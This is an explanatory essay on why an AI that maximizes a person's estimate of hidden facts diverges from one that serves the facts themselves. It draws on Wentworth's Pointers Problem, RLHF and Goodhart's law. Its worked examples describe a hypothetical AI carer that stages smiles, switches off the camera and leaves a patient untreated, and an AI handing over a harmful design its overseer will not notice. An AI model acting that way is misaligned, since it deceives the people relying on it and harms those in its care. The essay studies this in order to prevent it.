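# Optimizing a Person's Estimates of Hidden Variables versus the Variables Themselves

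## World models, hidden variables and expected utility

Suppose a child has a fever, and someone takes the child's temperature with a thermometer they have just held in cold water. The reading comes out normal, and a parent in the next room hears it and stops worrying, although the child still has a fever. Milder versions of this happen all the time. *Core Temperature Measurement* warns that a hot or cold drink shortly beforehand biases an oral reading.

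The same gap can arise whenever one party acts for another who can check the results only through evidence. Suppose the parent hands the child's care to an AI system. Its designers could give it the goal of making the parent as confident as possible that the child is well, or the goal of making the child well. The two goals often lead to the same actions, since curing the fever also lowers the thermometer reading. They lead to different actions when cooling the thermometer is easier than curing the child. The questions are what an AI system does under each goal and whether anyone can state the second goal precisely enough to build a system around it. The *valuer* is the person whose values the AI should serve, here the parent.

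### Observations and latent variables

An *observation* is evidence that someone receives, such as a number on a display, a picture, a log file or a friend's report. A *latent variable*, or hidden variable, is a quantity in someone's model of the world that they infer from observations rather than observe directly.

Body temperature is a latent variable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of digital, infrared and mercury-in-glass thermometers*, Pecoraro, Petri and colleagues (2020) reviewed 46 studies that compared thermometers. Their main accuracy analysis used rectal readings as the reference, but they note that even a rectal reading is only a proxy for the real temperature, which they call latent. If rectal thermometers tended to read high, some of the fevers that the other devices appear to miss would not be fevers.

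Most of what people think about consists of hidden variables, which they infer from data. In a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that human models of the world contain trees, rocks, cars and other people, while the raw data consist of light reaching the eyes and vibrations reaching the ears. Better reasoning does not always reveal the values of hidden variables, because the data may not contain enough information. For example, even a perfect reasoner with a video feed of a tree could not work out the position of every atom in it. A person can also care about variables they never estimate, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think of.

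Computer scientists build the same split into their models of decision-making. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a general framework in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent (the person or system choosing actions) receives an observation that may be noisy, partial or both. In Murphy's maze example, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different move. A normal temperature reading is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits both a healthy child and a sick child with a cold thermometer.

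### World models as causal graphs

A *world model* consists of the variables that someone takes the world to contain, with the probabilities and causal links between them. A convenient way to write one down is a *causal graph*, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The parent's model of the sickroom might be:

infection → body temperature → reading → parent's belief

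A fuller model has another arrow into the reading, from the cold water.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of model precisely. Each variable is a function of the variables whose arrows point to it and a random term for whatever the model leaves out. To represent someone making a choice, the graph also includes a decision and one or more utility variables. Arrows run into the decision from everything the chooser can see at that moment, so whether a variable counts as observed depends on whose decision it is. Body temperature and the glass of water are both hidden from a parent who hears only the thermometer reading, though the person holding the thermometer knows about the water.

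The arrows determine what happens under an *intervention*, which sets a variable to some value from outside. Formally, an intervention replaces the variable's function with a constant, which removes every arrow into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Suppose a drug brings the child's temperature down to 37 °C. The change passes along the arrows to the reading and then to the parent's belief. The infection is upstream of the temperature, so it does not change, and a parent who cares about the infection still needs to ask about it. Now suppose the cold water brings the reading down to 37 °C instead. The parent's belief changes as before, but the child's temperature does not.

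Correlations alone could not distinguish these two cases. In past records, low readings go with healthy children, and someone who knew only that might try to heal children by lowering readings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, illustrates this mistake with a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. A causal model rules out the mistake because it predicts the effects of interventions as well as which variables are correlated (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*).

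### Updating a belief

A belief about a latent variable is a probability distribution over its possible values. Bayes' rule gives the new distribution after an observation. For a latent variable L and an observation O,

P(L | O) = P(O | L) × P(L) / P(O).

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equals its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

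Real numbers exist for the fever case. Pooling nine studies of infrared thermometers that scan the artery at the temple, Pecoraro and colleagues estimated that the device detects 76% of fevers and correctly clears 96% of people without one, with 38 °C as the threshold for both the device and the rectal reference. They also worked out what this means for 1,000 people of whom 300 have a fever:

| | Reading of 38 °C or more | Reading below 38 °C | Total |
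|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 228 | 72 | 300 |
| No fever | 28 | 672 | 700 |
| Total | 256 | 744 | 1,000 |

A parent who knows only that the child comes from this group starts with a 30% probability of fever. If the reading is below 38 °C, the child is one of the 744 people in the middle column, 72 of whom have a fever, so the probability falls to 72/744, or about 10%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.24 × 0.30) / (0.24 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.70) = 0.072/0.744. A high reading would have raised the probability to 228/256, or about 89%.

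How much a temperature reading should change the parent's estimate depends on how it was produced. In *So, what's best?*, Turnbull, Putnam and colleagues (2024) tested thermometers at a hospital in Sierra Leone and also examined the temperatures that nurses had recorded with a non-contact device during routine triage. The triage readings detected only about 20% of the fevers that a rectal thermometer confirmed, and gave almost no false alarms. A normal reading from that device should therefore lower the parent's probability of fever only from 30% to about 26%.

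The cold water is the extreme case. If it forces the reading down whether or not the child is ill, a parent who knows about it learns nothing from a normal number and still puts the chance of illness at 30%. A parent who does not know about it lowers that estimate to 10%. The second parent's arithmetic is correct, but their world model is missing an arrow. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because it takes P(O | L) as given.

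Nobody carries out these updates in full for everything they believe. Murphy describes exact updating over hidden states as wildly intractable in general. Demski and Garrabrant raise a deeper difficulty, which is that a reasoner who is part of the world is smaller than the world and so cannot hold even one complete hypothesis about it, let alone a large collection. Bayes' rule is therefore an idealization of what people do, but the distinction between a fact and someone's estimate of it does not depend on that idealization. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people who judge an AI's work from incomplete evidence. Its results require only that each judge has some probability distribution over what happened, given what the judge saw, regardless of how the judge arrived at it.

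### Utility and expected utility

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the person performs the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, staying dry without one has 10, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are 4, 8 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The right choice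 therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature scales.

Expected utility theory doesn't require selfish preferences. A parent's utility can depend entirely on the child's health rather than on the parent's own peace of mind. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality but lists standing challenges, including goods that are hard to compare and people's aversion to risk. The simple version of the theory is enough to distinguish a fact from an estimate.

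Let L now stand for the true values of all the latent variables the valuer cares about, and O for the observations that reach the valuer. Two quantities follow:

- **U(L)** is the valuer's utility at the true latent values.
- **E_valuer[U(L) | O]** is the utility that the valuer expects, given the observations. To compute it, take every combination of latent values that the valuer thinks possible, multiply its utility by the probability the valuer gives it after seeing O, and add up the results.

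A person's estimate of a hidden variable is a fact about their mind, whereas the variable's actual value is a fact about the world, at least where the variable corresponds to something real.

Suppose the parent's utility is 10 if the child has no fever and 0 if the child has one. In the opening case the child has a fever, so U(L) = 0. A parent who hears the normal number and doesn't know about the water expects a utility of 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 0, or about 9. A parent who knows about the water expects 7. Telling the parent about the water therefore lowers expected utility from about 9 to 7 but leaves U(L) at 0. With the parent's preferences held fixed, only a change in the child's condition can change U(L).

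The two numbers can differ even when no one has reasoned badly. Even without cold water, a parent who hears a normal reading expects a utility of about 9, though the true utility can only be 0 or 10. The estimate is correct on average, because the 744 people in the table with normal readings have an average utility of about 9.

Lang and colleagues use other names for the same two quantities. They compare the actual value of a sequence of events with the value a human judge expects it to have, given the part the judge saw. *The Pointers Problem* argues that people want the actual value.

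### Policies, reinforcement learning and human feedback

A *policy* is a rule that takes what an agent has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. "Give the medicine if the reading is 38 °C or more" is a policy. In the graphs of Everitt and colleagues, the policy supplies the only function missing from the model, which is the one for the decision. The model then gives a probability for every outcome, and therefore an expected utility for the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

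*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which an agent uses experience to adjust its policy, aiming to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70 °F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches the heater on and off at random at first, then learns by trial and error to heat the room when it is cold. Murphy classes reinforcement learning as a case of maximizing expected utility, where the utility is the total reward. Whoever sets the reward determines whether it matches anything a person values.

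For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward. For example, people can recognize a helpful answer without being able to define one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, addresses this by training a model to produce what people rate highly. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments about which of several answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model produced in the first step. RLHF is now one of several stages in preparing a language model for use, along with methods such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

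Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective." Part of the reason is that a person who compares two answers can respond only to what is on the screen and what they infer from it, so the reward model learns from people's estimates of how good the answers are.

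## The claim that people value hidden facts and not their estimates of them

John Wentworth's case for serving U(L), and not the valuer's estimate of it, comes from *The Pointers Problem*, published in November 2020. Wentworth presents it as a string of observations about human values. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. What people value depends mostly on things they infer, such as other people's health, and not on their sense data.
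2. People value some things that they will never learn about.
3. They want these things to be so. They do not merely want to believe that they are so.
4. Therefore an AI that serves a person should serve the facts and not that person's estimate of them.

### Valuing things that one infers

People plausibly value things they infer. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes caring about dogs that are out of sight and silent. Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges, from an internal model built on earlier observations, that they are reasonably happy. By contrast, Hibbard uses the sights and sounds of films to update a model of a make-believe world, which plays a very different role in motivation. Wentworth adds that things that look the same can differ in value, such as a real smile and a rictus grin.

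A designer could still try to define an AI's goal in terms of its inputs. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) sees one advantage in this option, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the AI changes its theory of the world. De Blanc still rejects it because people build an AI to change something in its environment, any reward signal is only a proxy for that change, and the AI may manipulate the system that produces the signal.

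None of this yet shows that people value facts rather than their estimates of them. A parent's estimate of a child's temperature isn't sense data either, so someone could agree that people value inferred things and still hold that they want favorable estimates.

### Valuing things that one will never learn about

In a later review of the essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch a few names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. The people who paid would care a lot whether their names were on it, even though they might never find out if a technician removed the plaque at the last minute. Wentworth arrived at this example by thinking about the economics of firms, where it is sometimes impossible to tell, even in hindsight, who made a mistake, and then about outcomes whose quality nobody can judge in hindsight. The mathematics of utility does not require that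 people ever learn its value, though they tend to think they eventually will.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* quotes a similar case that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. Someone meets a stranger with a disease that is probably fatal and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the person never learns that the stranger was later cured. Parfit finds it implausible that the cure makes the person's life go better. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* agrees and argues that getting what one wants is a benefit only if one is aware of it. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) explains the case differently. It argues that even news of the cure would not seem to make the person better off, because they wanted the cure for the stranger's sake and not their own.

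This debate is about what is good for a person, and its participants assume that the person wants the cure. It therefore supports Wentworth's premise, which is only about what people want. It also shows that an AI's designers have to choose between serving everything the person wants and serving only the person's welfare. An AI built for the first aim would have a reason to cure the stranger, but one built for the second might not.

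The premise is harder to accept when the hidden facts are about strangers a person has never thought of, because it is not obvious how a mind could value a variable it never computes.

Wentworth's answer borrows the idea of *lazy evaluation* from programming. A program can represent an infinite list in little memory by storing a rule that generates the entries and computing each one only when it is needed. For the even numbers, the rule is to double the position, so the program can find that the 500th entry is 1,000 without computing the others. A person's world model could work the same way, storing general knowledge about people and places and applying it to a particular case when a question comes up. This would let a small mind represent a world much larger than itself.

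Choosing can be lazy too. Suppose a person's utility is f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ), where each X is the happiness of one of n people, and a choice between acts a and b affects only X₃. Write do(a) for the intervention of performing a. The difference in expected utility between the two acts is

E[f₃(X₃) | do(a)] − E[f₃(X₃) | do(b)],

because every other term is the same under both acts and cancels. The person can choose correctly without computing the other terms. One of those terms might be the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, on whom the choice has no effect that anyone could predict.

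The cancellation works because the terms are separate. Someone who cares about equality needs some idea of how everyone else is doing to value one person's happiness, so for them the shortcut is only approximate. Even so, lazy evaluation explains how someone can value a thing without having an estimate of it. The utility function includes the person in Mumbai, but until somebody asks, the valuer has no belief about that person for an AI to improve. The valuer's choices do not reveal the value either.

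### Wanting it to be so

The premise that people care about the facts themselves, and not just their beliefs about them, has drawn the most resistance. One reader objected in the essay's comments that human values are about estimates, which is why deception can make people happy. Another agreed that people want their friends to be happy and not just look happy, but argued that this is because false appearances usually break down, so people who care about their own future feelings have reason to want the truth.

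In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that gives its user any experiences they like while they float in a tank, convinced that everything is real. He meant it as an argument against *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, most people refuse to plug in when researchers ask them. They may value reality, or they may only dislike change, so Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers tried versions meant to reduce this *status quo bias*. De Brigard told people that they were already in a machine and could leave. Weijers asked about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality.

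In both of those experiments, life in the machine could be much more pleasant than real life, so people who valued both reality and pleasure might still have chosen the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story of Boris so that the machine would never break down, and he would be equally happy and believe his life was real whether or not he used it.

| Version | Chose reality |
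|---|---|
| Nozick's original, tested by Weijers | 84% |
| Shorter version, tested by Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Already in the machine; real life is in a maximum security prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Already in the machine; real life is that of a millionaire in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable (Weijers) | about 45% |
| Boris, with equal happiness (Rowland) | 90% |

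Of Rowland's 81 participants, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People with no preference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. That seems a good answer, but the result doesn't show how strong the preference is. When both lives are equally happy, even someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter loses nothing by choosing it.

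In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes refusals to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. These biases probably inflate the 84% figure. They explain Rowland's result less well, because Boris has no status quo to keep and the machine has no stated risk.

All of these experiments are about a person's own life, whereas Wentworth's examples are mostly about other people. Several participants, however, refused the machine because of their responsibilities to others, and one said that he could not ignore his husband and son. Philosophers discard such answers when they debate what is good for the chooser, because Nozick asked readers to set other people's needs aside. But the answers are useful as evidence about what people value, and they are close to what Wentworth has in mind, because a person who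 refuses a lifetime of pleasant experiences for a family's sake wants something for the family that the machine cannot supply.

Some values concern a person's own experience. People want to enjoy their food and to be free of pain, and the machine could satisfy both wishes. Rowland suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight, which fits the large number who would rather stay in the machine than wake up in prison. The same wish can also come from different values. Barrett discusses a father who wants his daughter to win an award. He may want her to win, or he may want the warm glow of having a successful child and care about the award only as a way to get it. In the second case, a convincing false report would give him everything he wanted. The premise is therefore true of most of what people value, but not all of it. An AI that assumed every value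 was about the outside world would misunderstand a father with the second motive.

### From the premises to what an AI should do

Wentworth's argument assumes that an AI should give people what they want, but what people want may depend on a mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke. If the person values health and enjoyment, and values smoking only as a means to enjoyment, Wentworth's conclusion implies that the AI should go by the real effects on health. The conclusion gives no clear answer if the person has come to value smoking for itself. It also assumes that the things people value exist, which is false when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

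Wentworth's main example shows how an AI that asks people what they prefer can fail to learn to serve the facts they value, rather than their estimates of them. The AI shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Nobody can examine a whole world, so the person judges by the pictures. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already treats that as important, its pictures probably won't show it, and the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another world, the pictures happen to include a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person ranks that world low.

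| World | Person's ranking | Ranking if the person dislikes genocide | Ranking if the person dislikes news of genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No genocide | High | High | High |
| Genocide, absent from the pictures | High | Low | High |
| Genocide, shown in a news broadcast | Low | Low | Low |

The AI has to find a preference that explains the rankings. The true preference, "dislikes genocide", gets the middle row wrong, while "dislikes news of genocide" fits all three rows. A system that learns by fitting the data will therefore choose the second and conclude that people prefer atrocities to go unreported. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, and more rankings of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Abram Demski, whose essays gave Wentworth the name "pointers", found the same difficulty with labeled examples. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an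 AI learns what counts as building a bridge from cases that people have labeled. The hypothesis that a bridge is whatever those people labeled as one will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does.

### Ranking actions in place of pictures

One possible repair is to drop the pictures. The AI lists the actions it could take, and the person ranks those. An unflattering fact can no longer escape judgment just because it was outside the frame, since the person now has to think through what each action would lead to. In symbols, the AI looks for the action a with the highest value of

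E_valuer[U(L) | do(a)],

which is the utility that the valuer expects if the AI does a. The expectation uses the valuer's own world model, because that is where the variables in L have their meaning. Wentworth agrees that this might work for an ideal reasoner, but it depends on three assumptions that real people do not meet.

One is unlimited computing power. A person asked to approve a new purchasing system for a country's hospitals cannot trace its effects on every patient, so the ranking omits any effects they fail to trace.

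The ranking also requires the person's model to be accurate about the hidden variables. A parent who has never considered that cold water affects a thermometer will misjudge an action that involves cold water, however long they think about it. This kind of error is hard to detect because people usually test a model by how well it predicts what they will observe, and two models can predict the same observations but describe the hidden variables differently.

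Finally, the person's model has to be able to represent the action. Someone from a premodern society has no variable for genetic engineering, so they could not compute the expectation needed to rank a plan to alter a crop's genes. More time or better data about familiar things would not help.

People can meet these assumptions well enough for small, familiar actions, such as deciding whether to give a child medicine now or in an hour. They fall furthest short on large or novel plans, where an AI's help would be most valuable.

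### Is the problem new, and is it one problem?

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* called its question important but not very novel, and compared it to the *ontological crisis* that de Blanc had described nine years earlier. An ontology here is the set of things that exist according to a model. De Blanc imagines an AI whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc's AI must translate a goal from its old model to its new one, while Wentworth's must translate the goal from a person's model to its own. The reviewer also thought the essay neglected learning. People revise their models all the time, so a realistic account would have to cover how their values apply across every model they might come to hold.

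Wentworth had credited Demski from the start, and in the later review claimed only that the essay uses the ordinary mathematics of expected utility to state a confusing problem. The complaint about novelty seems fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument. If anything, the earlier work by de Blanc and Hibbard supports the argument.

Another objection is that the essay treats two problems as one. A commenter argued that an advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean by their words, so it will already have variables that match theirs. Making the AI care about those variables is a separate task that would still remain. An alien could understand human happiness perfectly after a long conversation and still be indifferent to it, which is a very different problem from that of a child who believes in ghosts.

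Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximize how often a person presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what kind of generator the person has in mind, but it would still be willing to hand over a design with harmful side effects if the person is unlikely to notice them before pressing. If the AI has a concept that matches what the person wants, a correct goal is possible in principle, but the designers still have to identify that concept and build a training signal that refers to it.

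The commenter is right that an AI can understand what people value without being motivated to pursue it, and language models have made it less of a worry that AIs will misunderstand everyday concepts. But better understanding doesn't solve the problem in the button example. The person presses the button when the design looks good to them, so training rewards the AI for a high estimate, and an AI that understands the person better can also better predict what they will fail to notice.

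## The two objectives compared, with a worked example

Ana lives abroad, and an AI carer looks after her father at home. She sees him only in the pictures the carer sends. Her utility is 10 if he is well and 0 if he is ill. She believes he is well with probability 0.95 after a picture in which he smiles, 0.1 after a picture in which he doesn't, and 0.7 when no picture arrives. These beliefs are consistent if she expects about 71% of pictures to show a smile, because 0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.1 is about 0.7.

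If the carer treats her father, he is well with probability 0.8. Otherwise the probability is 0.5. If the carer doesn't interfere with the camera or the scene, the picture shows a smile exactly when he is well, but the carer can stage a smile or switch the camera off.

Each policy π that the carer might follow has two scores:

- **True(π) = E_π[U(L)]** is the latent objective, the average of Ana's utility at the true state of her father's health.
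- **Est(π) = E_π[E_valuer[U(L) | O]]** is the estimate objective, the average of the utility that Ana expects after seeing what the carer sends.

The outer average in both formulas is taken over what really happens under the policy. Only the inner expectation in the second formula uses Ana's beliefs. If the carer treats her father and sends honest pictures, Ana sees a smile 80% of the time, and when she does, she expects a utility of 9.5. The rest of the time she expects 1. The estimated score is therefore 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.8.

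| Policy | True score | Estimated score | Estimated minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, honest pictures | 8 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| No treatment, honest pictures | 5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| No treatment, staged smiles | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| No treatment, camera off | 5 | 7 | 2 |

A carer with the latent objective treats Ana's father, while one with the estimate objective stages smiles. Treating him as well would bring the true score to 8 but leave the estimated score at 9.5. Once every picture shows a smile, his health makes no difference to the estimate, so any drawback to treatment is enough for the carer to leave him untreated. A carer that doesn't treat him can also raise the estimate by switching the camera off, because Ana would worry less about silence than about bad news.

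### When a worse policy wins

The last column of the table is the *evaluation error*, Err(π) = Est(π) − True(π). Suppose that policy b is truly worse than policy a but has an estimated score at least as high. Because Est = True + Err, the second condition says that

True(b) + Err(b) ≥ True(a) + Err(a), and therefore

Err(b) − Err(a) ≥ True(a) − True(b).

A worse policy can win on the estimate only if its evaluation error rises by at least as much as its true value falls. Moving from honest treatment to staged smiles lowers true value by 3 points and raises evaluation error by 4.5 − (−0.2) = 4.7 points, so staging wins by 1.7 points, 9.5 to 7.8. Switching instead to no treatment with the camera off also lowers true value by 3 points but raises evaluation error by only 2.2, so it loses to honest treatment by 0.8. *The Pointers Problem* claims that an AI optimizing a person's estimate ends up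 optimizing for whatever biases it, and the inequality shows how much that bias must increase for a worse policy to win.

It also shows when the two objectives agree. If the evaluation error of every available policy lies between −e and e, the true value of the policy with the best estimate is at most 2e below that of the best policy. When the carer can send only honest pictures, its two policies differ by 0.45 in evaluation error and by 3 in true value, so maximizing Ana's estimate leads the carer to treat her father even though her beliefs are slightly inaccurate. Adding the option of staging smiles changes the result, although Ana's beliefs are the same.

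Lang and colleagues write evaluation error as the average amount by which the valuer overestimates minus the average amount by which they underestimate, and their theorem about RLHF rests on this algebra. Error can therefore rise through more overestimation or less underestimation. Under honest treatment, Ana overestimates by 1 when her father is ill and underestimates by 0.5 when he is well. Averaged over how often he is ill or well, her overestimation is 0.2 and her underestimation is 0.4. Under staged smiles without treatment, the averages are 4.75 and 0.25. Nearly all of the 4.7-point rise in error therefore comes from new overestimation. The remaining 0.15 comes from less underestimation, which falls only because her father is well less often.

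### If Ana knows what the carer does

Now suppose that Ana knows the carer's policy, understands its effects and updates her beliefs correctly. With every probability taken under that policy, her average estimate is

Σ_o P(o) Σ_l P(l | o) U(l) = Σ_l U(l) Σ_o P(l, o) = Σ_l P(l) U(l),

where o runs over the possible observations and l over the possible states of her father's health. The last sum is the true score. This is the *law of total expectation*: the average of correctly updated estimates equals the average of the thing estimated. It holds for clear pictures, blurred pictures and no pictures at all, so fooling Ana gains the carer nothing on average.

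If she knows that the carer gives no treatment and stages every smile, a smile is certain whether or not her father is well. She learns nothing from it, so she still puts the probability that he is well at 0.5 and expects a score of 5, which is the true score. If she knows the carer's policy in each case, her estimates are 8 for honest treatment and 5 for the other two policies, so honest treatment now scores highest on the estimate objective.

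Partial knowledge may be enough to make honest treatment the carer's best option, depending on what Ana believed beforehand. Suppose she can recognize a staged picture but can't tell whether the carer treated her father. A staged smile then has the same effect as no picture. Her probability that he is well stays at 0.7, and the carer scores 7, less than the 7.8 for honest treatment. But if her initial probability had been 0.8, the carer would have scored 8 without treating him, and neglect would again have scored higher than treatment.

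Being right about AI carers in general is not enough for Ana either. Suppose a fifth of them give no treatment and stage a smile in every picture, while the rest treat their patients and send honest pictures. Ana knows these proportions but not which kind of carer she has. She receives a smiling picture with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, and her father is both smiling in the picture and well with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. She therefore expects 10 × 0.74/0.84, or about 8.8, after a smiling picture and 0 after an unsmiling one.

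Ana's estimates average 7.4 across all the carers, which is correct. But a carer that stages smiles scores 8.8, while one that treats honestly scores only about 7.0, because a fifth of its pictures show no smile. Each carer gains by staging because Ana can't adjust her beliefs to that carer's own choice. If many carers switched to staging, she would trust smiles less, but that gives no single carer a reason to hold back.

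The AI therefore has an incentive to fool Ana only if she is mistaken about that particular AI. She may be wrong about how its policy produces the pictures or affects her father, or she may update incorrectly. The mistake must also raise the estimated scores of some policies more than others. If Ana overrated her father's health by one point whatever the carer did, every estimated score would rise by 1 and the ranking would stay the same. Lang and colleagues, who prove the equality for sequences of events, call its assumptions unrealistic. That seems right for anyone who judges a complicated AI system from its output, since they would have to know what it does in every situation, including the ones it keeps out of view.

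### Disappointment without deception

Estimates of the chosen option can be too high even when nobody stages anything. Suppose the carer has 100 treatment plans to choose from, and an unbiased but noisy test gives each plan a score. The plans' true values V and the test's errors Z are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is S = V + Z, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

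To find the average top score, start with the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its average is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. This is the case for the largest draw of a general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For n = 100 it comes to about 2.51, so the average top score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is error, and the winning plan is really worth about 1.8. A carer that reported the score at face value would overstate the plan by about 1.8, although its test is right on average for every single plan.

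This effect is the *optimizer's curse*, the subject of Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It grows with the number of options. If all are equally good, the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect shrinks when the options differ more in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because error is then less likely to determine which option is chosen.

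AI systems that improve themselves show the same pattern. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. In the main study, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

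### Why a calibrated estimate escapes

The cure is to estimate each plan's value by its *posterior mean*, which is its expected value after a Bayesian update on the score. In the example with 100 plans, this is

E[V | S] = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)) = S/2.

The top plan's score of 3.5 becomes an estimate of 1.8, which is what the plan is worth on average. By the law of total expectation, choosing the top-scoring plan does not bias this estimate, because the choice depends only on the scores and the posterior mean already takes them into account. A raw score equals the true value plus noise, so a high score is partly a sign of positive noise. With a calibrated posterior mean, the true value equals the estimate plus noise that averages zero however high the estimate is.

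Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so here the correction changes only what the carer should expect. The correction can change the choice when some tests are noisier than others. A plan that scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 4 has a posterior mean of 3/5 = 0.6. A plan that scores 1.5 on a test with an error variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, so it is the better choice.

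Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction. With 16 questions, the winning versions' measured advantage over the others in their round was 5.0 points too high on average, and a Bayesian correction brought it within 0.6 points of the real figure. But loops that used a Bayesian rule to decide which versions to keep ended up with no better results than loops that kept any apparent improvement. More accurate estimates therefore do not guarantee better choices, particularly when a system reuses the same questions every round.

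The correction also needs the right prior. Someone who wrongly thought the plans' true values had a standard deviation of 2 would multiply the top score by 0.8 and expect a true value of about 2.8. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that, after selection, Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior. Demski and Garrabrant point out that exact updating is often infeasible even with the right prior.

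### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. A smile is perfect evidence that Ana's father is well as long as the pictures are accurate, but once the carer maximizes Ana's estimate, every picture shows a smile even though he is well only half the time.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The 100 plans are a case of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another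 agent with different goals.

Staged smiles combine the last two. The carer alters the measure, as the teacher does, because its designers rewarded it for Ana's estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

These differences matter because regressional Goodhart with normal noise is fairly harmless. The plan with the top score has an average true value of 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the truly best plan and 0 for a random one, and searching more plans would raise the top-scoring plan's true value further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tests whether independent, normally distributed noise is the only problem. If it were, pushing a learned reward higher would always push the true reward higher too. In the paper's experiments the true reward rose and then fell,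 so there was another problem too.

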